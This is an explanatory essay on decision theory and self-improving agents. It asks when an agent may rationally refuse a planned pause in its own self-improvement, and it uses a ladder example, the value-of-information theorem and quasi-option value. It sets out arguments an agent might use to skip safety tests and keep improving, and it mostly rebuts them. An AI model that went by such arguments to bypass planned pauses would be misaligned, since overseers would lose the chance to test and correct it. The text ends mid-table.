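# Why self-improving agents may rationally refuse their own planned pauses

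## What is a planned pause, and what counts as refusing it?

A self-improving agent is a system that can change itself to achieve more than it could before. The usual example is a computer program that rewrites its own code, though much of the relevant theory began as theory about people, such as savers, gamblers, and smokers who mean to quit. A planned pause is a halt to self-improvement that the agent decides on in advance. It begins at a stated point and leaves time for testing or reflection before the agent resumes, if it does.

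Suppose an agent plans to improve itself twice and then pause to test whether a further improvement would be safe. Both improvements go well, but when the time comes to pause, the agent finds that it would now rather make the next improvement. A plan to pause has very little effect if the improved agent drops it whenever it would rather continue, though the agent may be right to continue, since it is now more capable than the agent that made the plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) treats puzzles of this kind as dynamic choice problems, in which each choice in a series seems well suited to a person's concerns but the series as a whole serves them badly.

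An improvement step is one change an agent makes to itself that increases what it can achieve and may carry a risk of damage. A successor is the agent after one or more of these steps. A plan gives an action for every situation the agent expects it might reach. Hu and Zhou (2024), in *From Time-inconsistency to Time-consistency for Optimal Stopping Problems*, write a plan as a probability of stopping at each combination of time and state. "Pause after two steps" is therefore only part of a plan, which also covers what to do after each possible result of the test.

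To compare a pause with a step, the agent needs a way to value uncertain outcomes, and the standard one is expected utility. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is to the agent. Expected utility multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, so a 95% chance of a utility of 100 and a 5% chance of a utility of 0 give an expected utility of 95. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes an approach that treats whether to gather more evidence as a practical question, so a pause can be given an expected utility too.

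An agent may also discount, which means giving a later benefit less weight than the same benefit now. Economists usually multiply a benefit t periods away by δᵗ, where δ is a fixed number between zero and one. An agent that discounts this way prefers a reward X one period from now to a reward Y two periods from now if δX is greater than δ²Y. One period later, it prefers X if X is greater than δY, which is the same condition, so its earlier choice stands. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that if a benefit's weight depends on how far off it is, only discounting at a constant rate guarantees that earlier and later choices agree. He called this the harmony case.

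### The ladder example

In this example, the agent climbs a ladder on which rung n is worth 200 minus 100 divided by 2 to the power n, so rungs 0 to 4 are worth 100, 150, 175, 187.5 and 193.75. The gain from each step is half the gain from the one before. The agent collects the value of its rung only when it stops, and each step up carries a 5% risk of losing everything, so the amount at stake grows as it climbs. The example does not discount later rewards, and it counts any loss from waiting as part of the loss from pausing.

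The agent can pause only at rung 2. Pausing lowers its payoff by 5 but lets it run a perfect test of whether the next step is safe. The agent therefore has three options at this rung.

| Option at rung 2 | Calculation | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| Stop for good | 175 | 175 |
| Step up untested, then stop | 0.95 × 187.5 | 178.125 |
| Pause, test, step up only if safe, then stop | 0.95 × 187.5 + 0.05 × 175 − 5 | 181.875 |

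The test changes what the agent does only if the next step is unsafe, which happens 5% of the time. The agent then stays where it is instead of climbing, and keeps the 175 it would otherwise have lost. On average, the test therefore saves 5% of 175, or 8.75. Testing uses up 5, so the pause leaves the agent 3.75 better off.

A pause gives the agent no reward but leaves it free to stop or climb later, whereas stopping for good delivers the reward and ends the climb. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, shows why this difference matters. In his setting, people decide when to launch a machine far more capable than themselves, so the party that pauses is not the party that improves, but the structure is close to the ladder's. He first compares launching at once with never launching. If people can expect 40 more years of life without the launch and 1,400 with a successful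 one, launching raises life expectancy as long as the risk of universal death is below about 97%. But when he adds the option of a deliberate pause between having the system and releasing it, a short pause comes out best for many settings of the model.

Real tests are less informative than the ladder's. In Bostrom's model, the probability that a system fails a test equals the system's actual risk. Such a test can expose a very risky system, but it is usually too weak to distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

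At rung 0, the agent has a 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.9025, probability of reaching rung 2. The plan with the pause is therefore worth about 164.1 at rung 0, and the plan that skips it about 160.8. Both figures are the rung 2 values multiplied by 0.9025, so the plan with the pause is worth more at both rungs. An agent will therefore refuse its planned pause only if its values or its beliefs about the next step have changed between the two rungs, or if it miscalculated at one of them.

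### Five reasons for going on

An agent refuses a pause only if it had planned one. The LessWrong Wiki's *Dynamic inconsistency* gives a test for inconsistency: you thought that if things turned out like X you should do Y, things did turn out like X, and you did not do Y. Someone who does not want to swim on Tuesday but swims on Wednesday is consistent, because Tuesday's wish concerned only Tuesday. Likewise, an agent that climbs past rung 1 with no plan on record to pause there has refused nothing. Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, notes that inconsistency disappears by construction if one looks only at what an agent does at each point and ignores its earlier intentions.

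Sometimes the agent continues past a planned pause because of information that it could have foreseen and that the plan should have covered. The pause is worthwhile only if the risk of the next step is above 5 divided by 175, about 2.9%. Suppose the agent knew from the start that on reaching rung 2 it would learn whether that risk was 2% or 8%, with even odds. The average is still 5%, but at 2% the test is worth only 3.5 and the agent should climb, while at 8% it should pause. Just before the agent learns the risk, "always pause at rung 2" is worth 181.875, and "pause at rung 2 if the risk is 8%" is worth 182.625. If the agent planned always to pause and then climbs at 2%, the fault is in the plan, which lacked a condition. Bostrom reaches a similar result for launches, where a plan should set a policy that responds to evidence instead of a date once tests can reveal how risky a system is.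 Once the agent has written such conditions into its plan, it can't later cite the same information as a reason to depart from it.

Unforeseen information is different. Hammond studies agents whose picture of their own options is incomplete and grows in ways they could not have described beforehand. On the ladder, the agent might discover at rung 2 that it can store a complete copy of itself before stepping, which its plan never considered. If the copy is easy to restore, a failed step does almost no harm, and the test is no longer worth 5. Refusal is then clearly rational. In Hammond's procedure, the agent enriches its model after each decision and then chooses again, which would be pointless if it had to keep the old plan regardless. One can still dispute whether the discovery was really unforeseeable, since an agent may know that surprises are coming without being able to list them.

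The plan may also have been a mistake from the start. The agent may have misjudged how much it would lose by pausing. If the loss was 10, the pause was never worthwhile. Or the agent may have planned to test and then to climb whatever the test showed, in which case it would lose 5 for nothing. Bostrom makes the second point about people, saying that the value of safety testing depends on whether they let the results affect their decisions. Dropping such a pause corrects an error, and even philosophers who think that agents should stick to their plans allow it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Michael Bratman thinks agents should keep a plan as long as there is no problem with it, and David Gauthier and Edward McClennen defend keeping plans that the agent did well to adopt. Still, an agent that skips the test because it would have ignored the result might do better to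 start acting on results.

Whether an agent should keep to a planned pause can also depend on what others do. Bostrom describes a developer that uses some of its lead over rivals to take extra precautions; its pause ends once a competitor catches up. If a rival's progress increases the loss caused by the ladder's pause from 5 to 9, the test's benefit no longer makes up for it, and an agent that cannot influence the rival's progress is uncontroversially right to continue. The case becomes contested when each side's conduct depends on what it expects of the other. Bostrom notes that a competitor might also agree to halt if the case for caution were strong, and that an agreed pause can turn into a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by cheating whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had cheated. Refusing the pause can then be correct for each agent individually,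 even though both would be better off if neither refused.

The real disagreement is over preferences that have shifted. *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Miller and Yampolskiy, 2019) gives an example. An agent divides the value of any reward by one plus the number of days until it arrives. On Monday it compares 16 on Tuesday with 30 on Wednesday. These are worth 8 and 10, so it plans to wait for the 30. On Tuesday they are worth 16 and 15, so it takes the 16. It has learned nothing in between, and its discounting rule has not changed. This is called time inconsistency, which means that an agent prefers one plan now but will prefer to depart from it later, even without unforeseen news. On the ladder, an agent with present bias, which gives extra weight to whatever happens now, might feel the loss of 5 as 10 once the pause was due, and 8.75 would not make up for it.

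Besides impatience, distorted probabilities can lead an agent to refuse a planned pause. Hu and Zhou model a gambler who plans to keep playing while she wins and leave when she loses, but does the opposite at the table because she distorts probabilities. Shefrin (2025), in a survey of changing utility functions, counts both procrastination and the dropping of plans about risk as events play out as dynamic inconsistency. Such inconsistency can also prolong a pause. Bostrom remarks that steep discounting of the near future could extend a pause indefinitely, as the party in charge thinks "not today" each time the date for resuming arrives.

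Strotz thought it was rational to act on the shifted preference, and not rational to keep following a plan merely because it was the best one when viewed from an earlier date. Miller and Yampolskiy agree that time inconsistency breaks no rule in the economists' definition of rationality, which requires preferences to be consistent at a given moment but not from one day to the next. Bratman, Gauthier and McClennen hold, for different reasons, that having adopted a good plan can make it rational to carry it out even against one's present preference. The arithmetic of the ladder can't settle this, because the two sides disagree about whether to use the calculations of the agent at rung 0 or those of its successor at rung 2.

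### Ulysses and four kinds of agent

The standard example comes from Homer's *Odyssey*. The Sirens live on an island near the shortest sea route, and sailors who hear them sing go ashore and die there. The sorceress Circe warns Ulysses of this before he sets out.

A naive agent makes the best plan at each moment and wrongly expects its later selves to carry it out. It is like a sailor who steers close to the Sirens' island to save time, intending to sail on, but stays when he hears their song. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices correctly and picks the best plan it will actually carry out, so it takes the long way round and gets home late. A resolute agent carries out an earlier plan because it adopted that plan, even if it would choose differently when deciding afresh. It would hear the song, long to land, and hold its course. A precommitted agent has already acted to remove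 a later option or make it less attractive. Ulysses does this when he stops his crew's ears with wax and has them tie him to the mast, with orders to tighten the ropes if he begs for release.

On the ladder, foresight alone does not restore the pause. A sophisticated agent knows it will skip the test and so doesn't count on it, but climbing to rung 2 and beyond is still worth about 160.8, more than stopping lower down. At the bottom of the ladder, a device that held the agent to the pause would be worth up to 3.4 to it, the difference in value between the plans with and without the pause.

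The story of Ulysses and the Sirens supports more than one explanation of the refusal. Strotz took his epigraph from it, and economists have usually read it as a tale of changing tastes. Hammond reads it as a tale of missing possibilities, because the sailors who died had a model that included only a choice between a short route and a long one. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks his students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. In Homer, they have Circe's warning that the song does the damage, which is a reason to trust the Ulysses who gave the orders before hearing it. The question is harder for a self-improving agent, because its successor is designed to be more capable and may be the better judge of whether a pause is worth having, but may also have shifted preferences.

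### A strong claim and a weak one

An agent at rung 2 may defend its refusal with the strong claim that further improvement is always worth more than stopping. The weak claim, that further improvement is sometimes worth more, is true on the ladder, since an untested step from rung 2 is worth 178.125 and stopping there is worth 175. The strong claim fails one rung higher, where stopping is worth 187.5 and another step is worth about 184.1. An agent that acted on the strong claim at every rung would never collect anything, because it collects only when it stops. Ladders with larger gains or smaller risks may behave differently, so refuting the strong claim in general would take more than one example.

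Even if that were true, it would not be an argument against the pause, because both claims compare improving with stopping, and an agent that pauses has not stopped. At rung 2, the agent can be right that continuing is better than stopping and still do better by giving up 5 to run the test first. To justify refusing, it would have to show that a step now is better than a step after the test. For an agent that would heed the result, this holds only if the next step's risk is below 2.9% or the pause means giving up more than 8.75.

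## Why does learning more before stopping seem always worthwhile?

At rung 2 the agent might also defend skipping the test by arguing that one more step can't hurt, because it will know more afterward and more knowledge never makes a choice worse. The argument is tempting because this claim about knowledge is close to a real theorem of decision theory. But the theorem applies only when the agent can get the information without giving anything up or changing its options, and an improvement step doesn't meet those conditions.

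### The free-information theorem

Suppose an agent must choose between improving itself once and staying as it is. The change has a 0.8 probability of being sound, with a utility of 100, and a 0.2 probability of being harmful, with a utility of −300. Staying as it is has a utility of 0. If the agent chooses now, improving has an expected utility of 80 − 60 = 20, so it improves.

Now the agent can run a free and perfect test before deciding. If the test shows that the change is sound, the agent improves and gets 100. Otherwise it holds and gets 0. Its expected utility with the test is 80, so it should be willing to give up as much as 60 in utility for the test. The whole gain comes from avoiding the loss of 300 when the change is harmful.

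The theorem generalises this to any case where information is free and the agent will have the same options after learning it. In such cases, learning before choosing has at least as high an expected utility as choosing at once. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, adds that for learning first to have strictly higher expected utility, there must be some chance that the agent will learn something that makes its original choice no longer the best.

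To prove this, let g(k, j) be the probability of test result k multiplied by the expected utility of option j given that result. In the example, these values are in the two middle columns.

| | Change is sound | Change is harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improve | 0.8 × 100 = 80 | 0.2 × −300 = −60 | 20 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Better option for each result | 80 | 0 | 80 |

An agent that chooses now has to pick one option for both columns, and the best it can do is the larger of the two row totals. An agent that learns first can pick the larger entry in each column. That entry is at least as large as the one in the row the uninformed agent would have picked, and this is still true after adding up the columns:

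Σₖ maxⱼ g(k, j) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(k, j)

The average of the maxima is at least the maximum of the averages. Skyrms points out in *The Value of Knowledge* that the two quantities differ only in whether averaging or maximizing comes first.

An imperfect test can still help. Suppose it passes 90% of sound changes and 30% of harmful ones. The agent improves after a pass and holds after a fail, which is worth 72 − 18, or 54. That is 34 more than it would get without the test. A much weaker test might pass 60% of sound changes and 50% of harmful ones. Improving after a fail would still contribute 32 − 30, or 2, so the agent would improve whatever the result, and the test would neither help nor hurt.

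The guarantee covers only expected utility as the agent calculates it beforehand, since true information can still lead to a worse outcome. In Pettigrew's example, someone thinks sun, wind and rain are equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8 to them in any weather, while going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Without more information they would stay in, because going out averages only 7. If they learn that it is not raining, going out averages 10, so they go out. If it turns out to be windy, they get 6 instead of the 8 they would have had indoors. Before they learned anything, though, finding out whether it was raining had an expected utility of about 9.3, compared with 8 for deciding without finding out.

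### Where the theorem came from

Philosophers reached this result through a puzzle about evidence. In 1921, John Maynard Keynes treated a probability as a relation between a statement and a body of evidence. A. J. Ayer objected to this view in 1957, using the example of a horse race. A horse has one probability of winning given that the champion jockey is riding it, and perhaps another given that fact and many others about the race. Both probabilities are correct relative to their evidence, so why should a bettor prefer the one based on more? Keynes had found a similar question "highly perplexing".

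Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the published solution back to Hosiasson, a Warsaw logician, in 1931. Torsell illustrates Hosiasson's argument with coins drawn from a bag, where red coins land heads 80% of the time and blue coins 30%. Before each toss, a bettor picks one gamble from a fixed set. A bettor who can't see the colours picks the same gamble every time, while one who can see them may pick a different gamble for each colour. The second bettor could always copy the first, so she picks a different gamble only when she expects to do at least as well.

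Frank Ramsey, who died in January 1930, sketched a version of the result in two manuscript pages that Skyrms found in 1986. L. J. Savage proved it independently in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). I. J. Good's three-page note of 1967, written in reply to Ayer, became the standard reference in philosophy. Good remarked that seventeen distinguished philosophers of science had overlooked the connection between using all one's evidence and maximising expected utility.

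Savage's explanation is the most useful one for the question of pausing. He remarked that "the person is free to ignore the observation," as quoted in Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*. An agent that gets more information can still do anything it could have done without it.

### What the proof relies on

If learning has a downside, as the ladder's test does, the agent has to subtract that loss from the benefit, and the theorem alone doesn't settle whether learning is worthwhile. The theorem also requires that what the agent learns is true and that exactly one of the possible results holds in each case.

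The argument for learning more before stopping assumes that the options will still be available afterward. Skyrms illustrates this with an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment, but lights it beforehand to check that it's dry, which uses it up.

The proof also assumes that the agent can trust its later self. The agent must be certain that it will update correctly, meaning that its new probability for anything will equal its old probability for that thing given the evidence, and that it will then choose the best option. Skyrms illustrates how each condition can fail with a prisoner who expects a worm in his brain to make him believe the opposite of whatever an experiment shows, and a compulsive loser who learns properly but then picks the worst option available. Wheeler lists a further requirement, that the agent's preferences over outcomes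 stay the same.

A self-improving agent can't take these conditions on its later self for granted, because an improvement step changes how it updates and chooses. But Skyrms shows that the theorem doesn't require a particular experiment or even new data. It also covers a change of belief that comes from thinking harder, as long as the agent trusts the change in advance. Trusting it means that if the agent supposes its later self will give a claim a probability of 0.7, then on that supposition it gives the claim 0.7 now. Ulysses doesn't trust the change the Sirens will cause, because he expects their song to persuade him that the rocks are safe when they are just as dangerous as before.

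Free information can be harmful when such conditions don't hold. But the argument against pausing is flawed even for an agent that completely trusts its successor.

### The argument for one more step

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. An improvement step leaves the agent better informed.
2. Better information never lowers expected utility.
3. So one more improvement step never lowers expected utility.

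Since the same reasoning is available on every rung, an agent that accepted it would never pause, and would never stop either.

The first premise is often reasonable. A successor may understand its own design better or predict further ahead, and it will at least know whether the latest step did damage. The agent can treat all of this as learning if it trusts its successor in Skyrms's sense.

The argument fails at its second premise, which is true only of information that is free and leaves the agent's options open. An improvement step is itself one of those options, and taking it in order to learn rules out holding. Suppose the agent in the table improves to find out whether improving is harmful. It learns exactly what it would have learned from the perfect test, but too late to hold, so it is left with the "Improve" row, which is worth 20. The same information was worth 60 before the step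 and is worth nothing afterwards. Savage's explanation fails here too, because the agent can't ignore a failed improvement the way it could ignore a test result.

The theorem supports the pause when it is applied correctly. It shows that testing before choosing is better than choosing now, as long as the test prevents more loss than it causes.

A defender of the argument could reply that the valuable information concerns later steps. Perhaps the successor on rung 3 will be able to tell, without giving up any value, whether the step to rung 4 is safe. Reaching rung 3 would then be worth about 193.4 instead of 187.5. The value of taking the untested step from rung 2 would rise from about 178.1 to 183.8, but the value of testing first would rise by the same amount, from about 181.9 to 187.5, because both plans reach rung 3 with probability 0.95. Pausing to test would still be better by 3.75.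 The successor's knowledge is therefore a reason not to stop permanently at rung 2, but it doesn't affect whether to test before going on.

One could also misuse the theorem to defend a pause that never ends, on the grounds that there is always another free test to run. Skyrms answers that an agent which always accepted more free information would never act. The proof compares choosing now with learning first and then choosing, so it doesn't cover a policy of learning forever, which never reaches a choice. Real deliberation also takes time and effort, and eventually another test would add too little to justify them.

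### Steps that the agent cannot take back

In the 1970s, economists thinking about land use worked out the case for waiting before an irreversible step. Arrow and Fisher introduced quasi-option value in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published a closely related analysis the same year. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if there is uncertainty and a chance to learn more.

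Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a simple version. An owner can preserve or develop a tract of land in each of two periods. Development is permanent, and the owner learns its future benefits at the start of the second period. If the owner has already developed the land, this news is useless. If not, the owner can still act on it. Write B(0, θ) for the second-period benefit of undeveloped land and B(1, θ) for that of developed land, where θ stands for whatever the owner doesn't yet know. Quasi-option value is then

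E[max{B(0, θ), B(1, θ)}] − max{E[B(0, θ)], E[B(1, θ)]}

where E means the average over what θ might be. This is the average of the maxima minus the maximum of the averages, so by the inequality behind the free-information theorem it is never negative.

For the agent with one improvement to consider, the quasi-option value is 80 − 20, or 60. Suppose that waiting for the test result lowers the payoff by 10. A planner who replaced the uncertain payoff with its average would see no point in waiting, because improving later would be worth 20 − 10, or 10, and improving now would be worth 20. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, made this mistake. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) describes the correction as a tax on immediate development. If the planner subtracts 60 from the value of improving now, it falls to −40, and waiting, at 10, is better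 by 50. That margin is correct, because waiting is really worth 70 and improving now is worth 20.

Even when quasi-option value is positive, the agent should sometimes act without waiting. If waiting cost 70, quasi-option value would still be 60, but waiting would be worth only 10 and the agent should improve at once. Fisher and Hanemann wrote their note because A. Myrick Freeman had confused quasi-option value with the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) also distinguishes quasi-option value from the value of information in the decision as a whole. When waiting costs 10, for example, the chance to learn raises the best result the agent can expect by 50, not 60. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* (Bernanke, 1980) concludes that a firm should make an irreversible investment only when deferring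 it costs more than the information from waiting is worth. On the ladder, deferring costs 5 and the information is worth 8.75, so the agent should wait.

Some changes are easier to reverse than others. If the agent could undo a harmful change and lose only 20 instead of 300, improving first and undoing the change if necessary would be worth 80 − 4, or 76. That is better than testing first, which loses 10. With these numbers, improving is the better way to learn whenever reversing a harmful change loses less than 50. But this assumes that someone will notice the harm and reverse it. If the successor has to do this, the agent would be relying on the conditions that a harmful change is most likely to break, because the damage may have affected the successor's judgement.

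Larger gains can be a reason to move more slowly. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model a society that learns about a technology's risks over time, and find that gradual adoption is best. If the possible damage is large and grows in proportion to the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth calls for slower adoption. The ladder is similar in that a test at a higher rung protects more.

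### When only improving teaches

The argument so far assumes that the agent can learn without improving. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning, and they accept Freeman's point that the advice changes if information comes only from development. Their example is oil off the California coast. Only drilling can confirm that a structure under the seabed holds oil in commercial quantities, so the owner learns little by waiting, and the need for information strengthens the case for some development.

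How much the agent develops depends on how much it must do to learn. Suppose that no test exists for the single improvement discussed earlier, but that the agent can make a fraction f of the change first. Gains and losses are proportional to f, and this trial shows whether the whole change is sound. If it is, the agent completes the change and gets 100 in all. If not, it stops with a loss of 300f. The plan is worth 80 − 60f, which is 74 for a trial of one tenth and 50 for a trial of one half, while making the whole change at once is worth 20. A trial can also justify starting on a change that would otherwise be a bad bet. If the probability of harm were 0.3, the whole change would be worth −20, but beginning with a tenth of it would be worth 61.

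Learning by improving therefore undermines the advice to wait, and instead supports taking the smallest step from which the agent can learn enough. Freeman assumed that any development would reveal everything, but Fisher and Hanemann object that it might not. A self-improving agent has particular reason to doubt Freeman's assumption, because a small change may work well where a large one would fail. On the ladder, however, there are no small changes, and a failed step loses everything, so nobody is left to use the lesson.

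Fisher and Hanemann also doubt that oil wells are typical. The main uncertainty about developing wild land is usually the environmental cost, and people can study that without developing anything, for instance by researching the medicinal properties of local plants. What kind of learning a self-improving agent can do is also a factual question. It can learn by testing if it can build its proposed successor and examine it before handing over control, but it may have to learn by improving if faults appear only once the successor is in use.

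An agent will often need both to scale up and to wait before it has learned enough. In *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026), a firm learns about a technology by scaling it up, which it can't reverse, and by letting time pass, which delays the gains. Some side effects become visible only when the technology has reached a certain scale and enough time has gone by, and new information can change the meaning of earlier signals. An agent in that position won't learn enough by staying at a small scale or by scaling up without a break. It has to scale up some way and then wait, which is roughly a planned pause. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore favour a cap on how far the technology may grow in each period, adjusted as evidence comes in. Staying below a level that looks attractive today preserves the option of never reaching it if later evidence is bad.

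The agent might still argue that its successor would make better use of a pause, so the pause should come later. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines this trade-off for a laboratory that divides its computing power between serving customers, making its AI models more capable, and doing safety research. Later safety research may achieve more, because the laboratory has stronger models to work with and its findings have less time to go out of date. But until then, the laboratory runs the earlier risks without protection. Gan notes that a late pause can't repair an earlier breach of a risk limit.

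Gan also considers a policy of learning first, in which the laboratory does only safety research for a period and then follows the development path it would have taken at full speed. Because computing power grows in the meantime, development takes a smaller share of it, leaving more for safety. In a scenario based on forecasters' judgements, one version of this policy leaves an 8% probability of catastrophe, compared with 75% for development at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service. The 8% applies when safety research is only just productive enough for the laboratory to meet its limits on both risk and delay. The policy also becomes harder to guarantee if early research loses its value for later models.

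The ladder shows roughly how much better the later test would have to be. Suppose the agent can pause only once, at rung 2 or rung 3. Its expected utility at rung 2 is about 181.9 if it pauses straight away, and about 179.0 if it climbs untested to rung 3 and pauses there at the same cost of 5. Postponing the pause is better only if the successor can run an equally good test at a cost of less than about 2.

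## When can further learning or self-improvement leave an agent worse off?

An agent that wants to skip the test at rung 2 could argue that the test itself would do harm. The free-information theorem rules this out only when its conditions hold, and philosophers have found cases where each condition fails. Many of these cases are contrived, and few give an agent on the ladder a reason to climb without testing. The condition that matters most for a self-improving agent is a more ordinary one, that it expects the successor who reads the result to reason well and still want what the agent wants now.

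### Information that changes the outcomes

Good's theorem assumes that learning something doesn't change what the options are worth. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, describes a reader choosing between a crime novel and a biography. She prefers the novel for its suspense, but if she first reads a plot summary that names the villain, she will prefer the biography. Suppose the novel is worth 10 to her unspoiled and 2 spoiled, and the biography is worth 6. Choosing without the summary gives her 10, and reading it first gives her 6. This is true whichever decision theory she accepts. Savage remarked that a person is free to ignore an observation, but this reader can't forget the villain's name at will.

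Other people may also react to what an agent knows. Suppose an agent and a partner can start a joint project only if both agree. If they don't start it, each gets 0. The world is in one of two equally likely states.

| | State A | State B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's payoff | 10 | −4 | 3 |
| Partner's payoff | −4 | 10 | 3 |

If neither knows the state, both agree and each expects 3. If the agent learns the state and the partner knows this, the agent will agree only in state A, where the partner loses 4, so the partner refuses and both get nothing. The agent would have given up as much as 3 to convince the partner that it hadn't learned the state. If it had learned the state in secret, it could have backed out in state B and averaged 5 instead of 3.

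The proof assumes that the agent's learning doesn't affect anything else its payoff depends on, so it leaves out the partner's reaction. Improvement steps can cause the same trouble as tests, because if others can see that an agent has become better informed, they may refuse agreements they would have accepted before.

### Boxes and predictors

In a case that Schwarz calls Rain, an agent chooses between a black box and a white box, and may first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. A reliable predictor has already put money in only one of the boxes. She put $1 in the black box if she predicted that the agent would look, and $2 in the white box if she predicted that it wouldn't. The agent thinks the two predictions are equally likely.

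The case depends on causal decision theory, under which an agent values an act by what it would bring about and treats as fixed whatever it can't influence, such as the contents of the boxes. Beforehand, the white box is worth $1 (half of $2) and the black box $0.50 (half of $1). If the agent doesn't look, it takes the white box. If it looks, it concludes that the predictor probably foresaw that it would look, and takes the black box. Judged beforehand, that choice is worth only $0.50, so the agent prefers not to look. The agent is misled by the evidence that its own looking gives it about the boxes, and the weather is irrelevant.

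Schwarz's Middle Knowledge also assumes causal decision theory. In its example, a psychologist has worked out which of two boxes the agent would take if it had no evidence favouring either, and has put $1 in that box. Someone who saw where the money went offers the agent a note naming the box, and the agent is 90% confident that the note is right. If the agent reads the note, it will take the named box and can expect $0.90, but if it picks a box without reading the note, it can expect $1. The proof fails here because it assumes that the value of choosing equals the value of whichever option looks best beforehand. An agent with no idea which box it will pick would value each at $0.50, yet it expects to earn $1 by picking.

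Newcomb Revelation depends instead on evidential decision theory, under which an agent values an act by how good the news would be that it had performed the act. In Newcomb's problem, a transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds $1 million if a predictor expected the agent to take only the opaque box, and nothing otherwise. An evidential agent takes only the opaque box, since doing so is strong evidence that the million is there. Schwarz adds an offer to look inside the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor has taken into account how the agent would respond to the offer. An agent that looked would then take both boxes whatever it saw, because that would gain it another $1,000. The predictor will have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty, so an agent that looks can expect $1,000 instead of a likely million. A causal agent would take both boxes anyway, so it loses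 nothing by looking.

These cases count against the claim that the theorem holds under every decision theory. They matter less on the ladder, where nobody sets the payoffs by predicting whether the agent will run the test.

### Evidence that an agent can't read exactly

The proof requires that exactly one of the possible results holds in each case. Ahmed and Salow question this in *Don't Look Now* with the example of an unmarked clock whose single hand points in one of 60 directions. Someone who glances at the clock can tell where the hand is only to within one position on either side. They can narrow it to 52, 53 or 54 if the hand points to 53, and to 51, 52 or 53 if it points to 52. These results overlap, since both are true when the hand is at 52 or 53.

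Now suppose the viewer can buy a bet on an odd position or a bet on an even one. Each costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins. Without looking, the viewer gives each bet a 50% chance and buys neither. If the hand is at 53 and the viewer looks, two of the three positions the viewer can't rule out are even, so the bet on even seems 67% likely to win. The viewer buys it and loses 60 cents, because 53 is odd. At every even position, the viewer likewise buys the bet on odd. Looking therefore guarantees a loss, and the viewer can work this out before looking.

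Ahmed and Salow argue that the viewer can't avoid the loss by noticing that the true position is always in the middle of the range. That would require knowing exactly which range the glance had left open, and an inexact glance doesn't provide that. They add that even if the viewer is more confident in the middle position than in its neighbours, the problem remains at a suitable price for the bets, as long as each neighbour keeps a probability above 25%. They accept that philosophers disagree about whether evidence can work this way, but think that a supposed platitude shouldn't depend on the answer. An agent reading a borderline score on a safety test might face a similar difficulty. The ladder's test avoids it by giving a clear pass or fail.

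### Agents with other ways of weighing uncertainty

The theorem also assumes that the agent has exact probabilities and maximises expected utility. Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, consider an agent with imprecise beliefs, represented by a set of probabilities instead of a single one. Two urns hold ten marbles each. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but the agent doesn't know how they are divided between the urns. A coin toss determines which urn a marble is drawn from. A bet on black gains 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white.

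Before the agent learns which urn the coin picked, the probability of black is exactly one half, so the bet has an expected utility of 1. Once it learns the urn, the probability could be anything from 0 to 1, and the expected utility anything from −1 to 3. An agent that judges each option by its lowest expected utility will now decline the bet and get 0. It would therefore give up any amount of utility less than 1 to avoid learning the urn. Grünwald and Halpern, in *When Ignorance is Bliss*, also find that an agent with a set of probabilities can do better by ignoring information, even when it is relevant.

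Bradley and Steele compare such an agent to a committee whose members each have exact probabilities. Each member would want to learn which urn it was if she alone made the later choice. But the committee will make that choice, and she may expect the committee to choose badly. Bradley and Steele favour a more permissive rule, which excludes an option only if every member expects some other option to do better. Under this rule, the agent may pay to avoid free information but never has to.

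Exact probabilities can also cause trouble when there are infinitely many possibilities. Suppose someone picks two whole numbers, and the agent thinks every number is equally likely to be picked. This is possible only if its probabilities are merely finitely additive, meaning that they must add up in the usual way only for finitely many possibilities at a time. Each number then has probability zero, although some number is certain to be picked. By symmetry, the agent may think each of the two numbers is equally likely to be the larger. But when it learns the first number, it becomes certain that the second is larger, because only finitely many numbers are smaller than the first and infinitely many are larger.

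The agent is now offered a bet that gains 1 if the second number is larger and loses 3 otherwise. Without further information, the bet is worth −1 and the agent declines. After learning the first number, whatever it is, the agent accepts. Because learning the number would lead it to accept a bet it now values at −1, it would give up as much as 1 to avoid learning it. Joseph Kadane, Mark Schervish and Teddy Seidenfeld showed in 2008 that an agent with such probabilities may pay to avoid free information. Improper priors, which statisticians use to represent ignorance, spread an infinite total weight over an infinite range. The lecture notes *Remarks on Improper "Ignorance" Priors* connect them to merely finitely additive probabilities and warn that the law of conditional expectations can fail, so today's expectation need not be the average of the expectations one might have after learning.

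Lara Buchak's risk-weighted utility departs from the theorem differently, by letting an agent care especially about avoiding bad outcomes. Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* gives an example with two lotteries.

| | Event 1 (probability 1/6) | Event 2 (probability 1/3) | Event 3 (probability 1/2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Lottery 2 | −1 | 4 | 0 |

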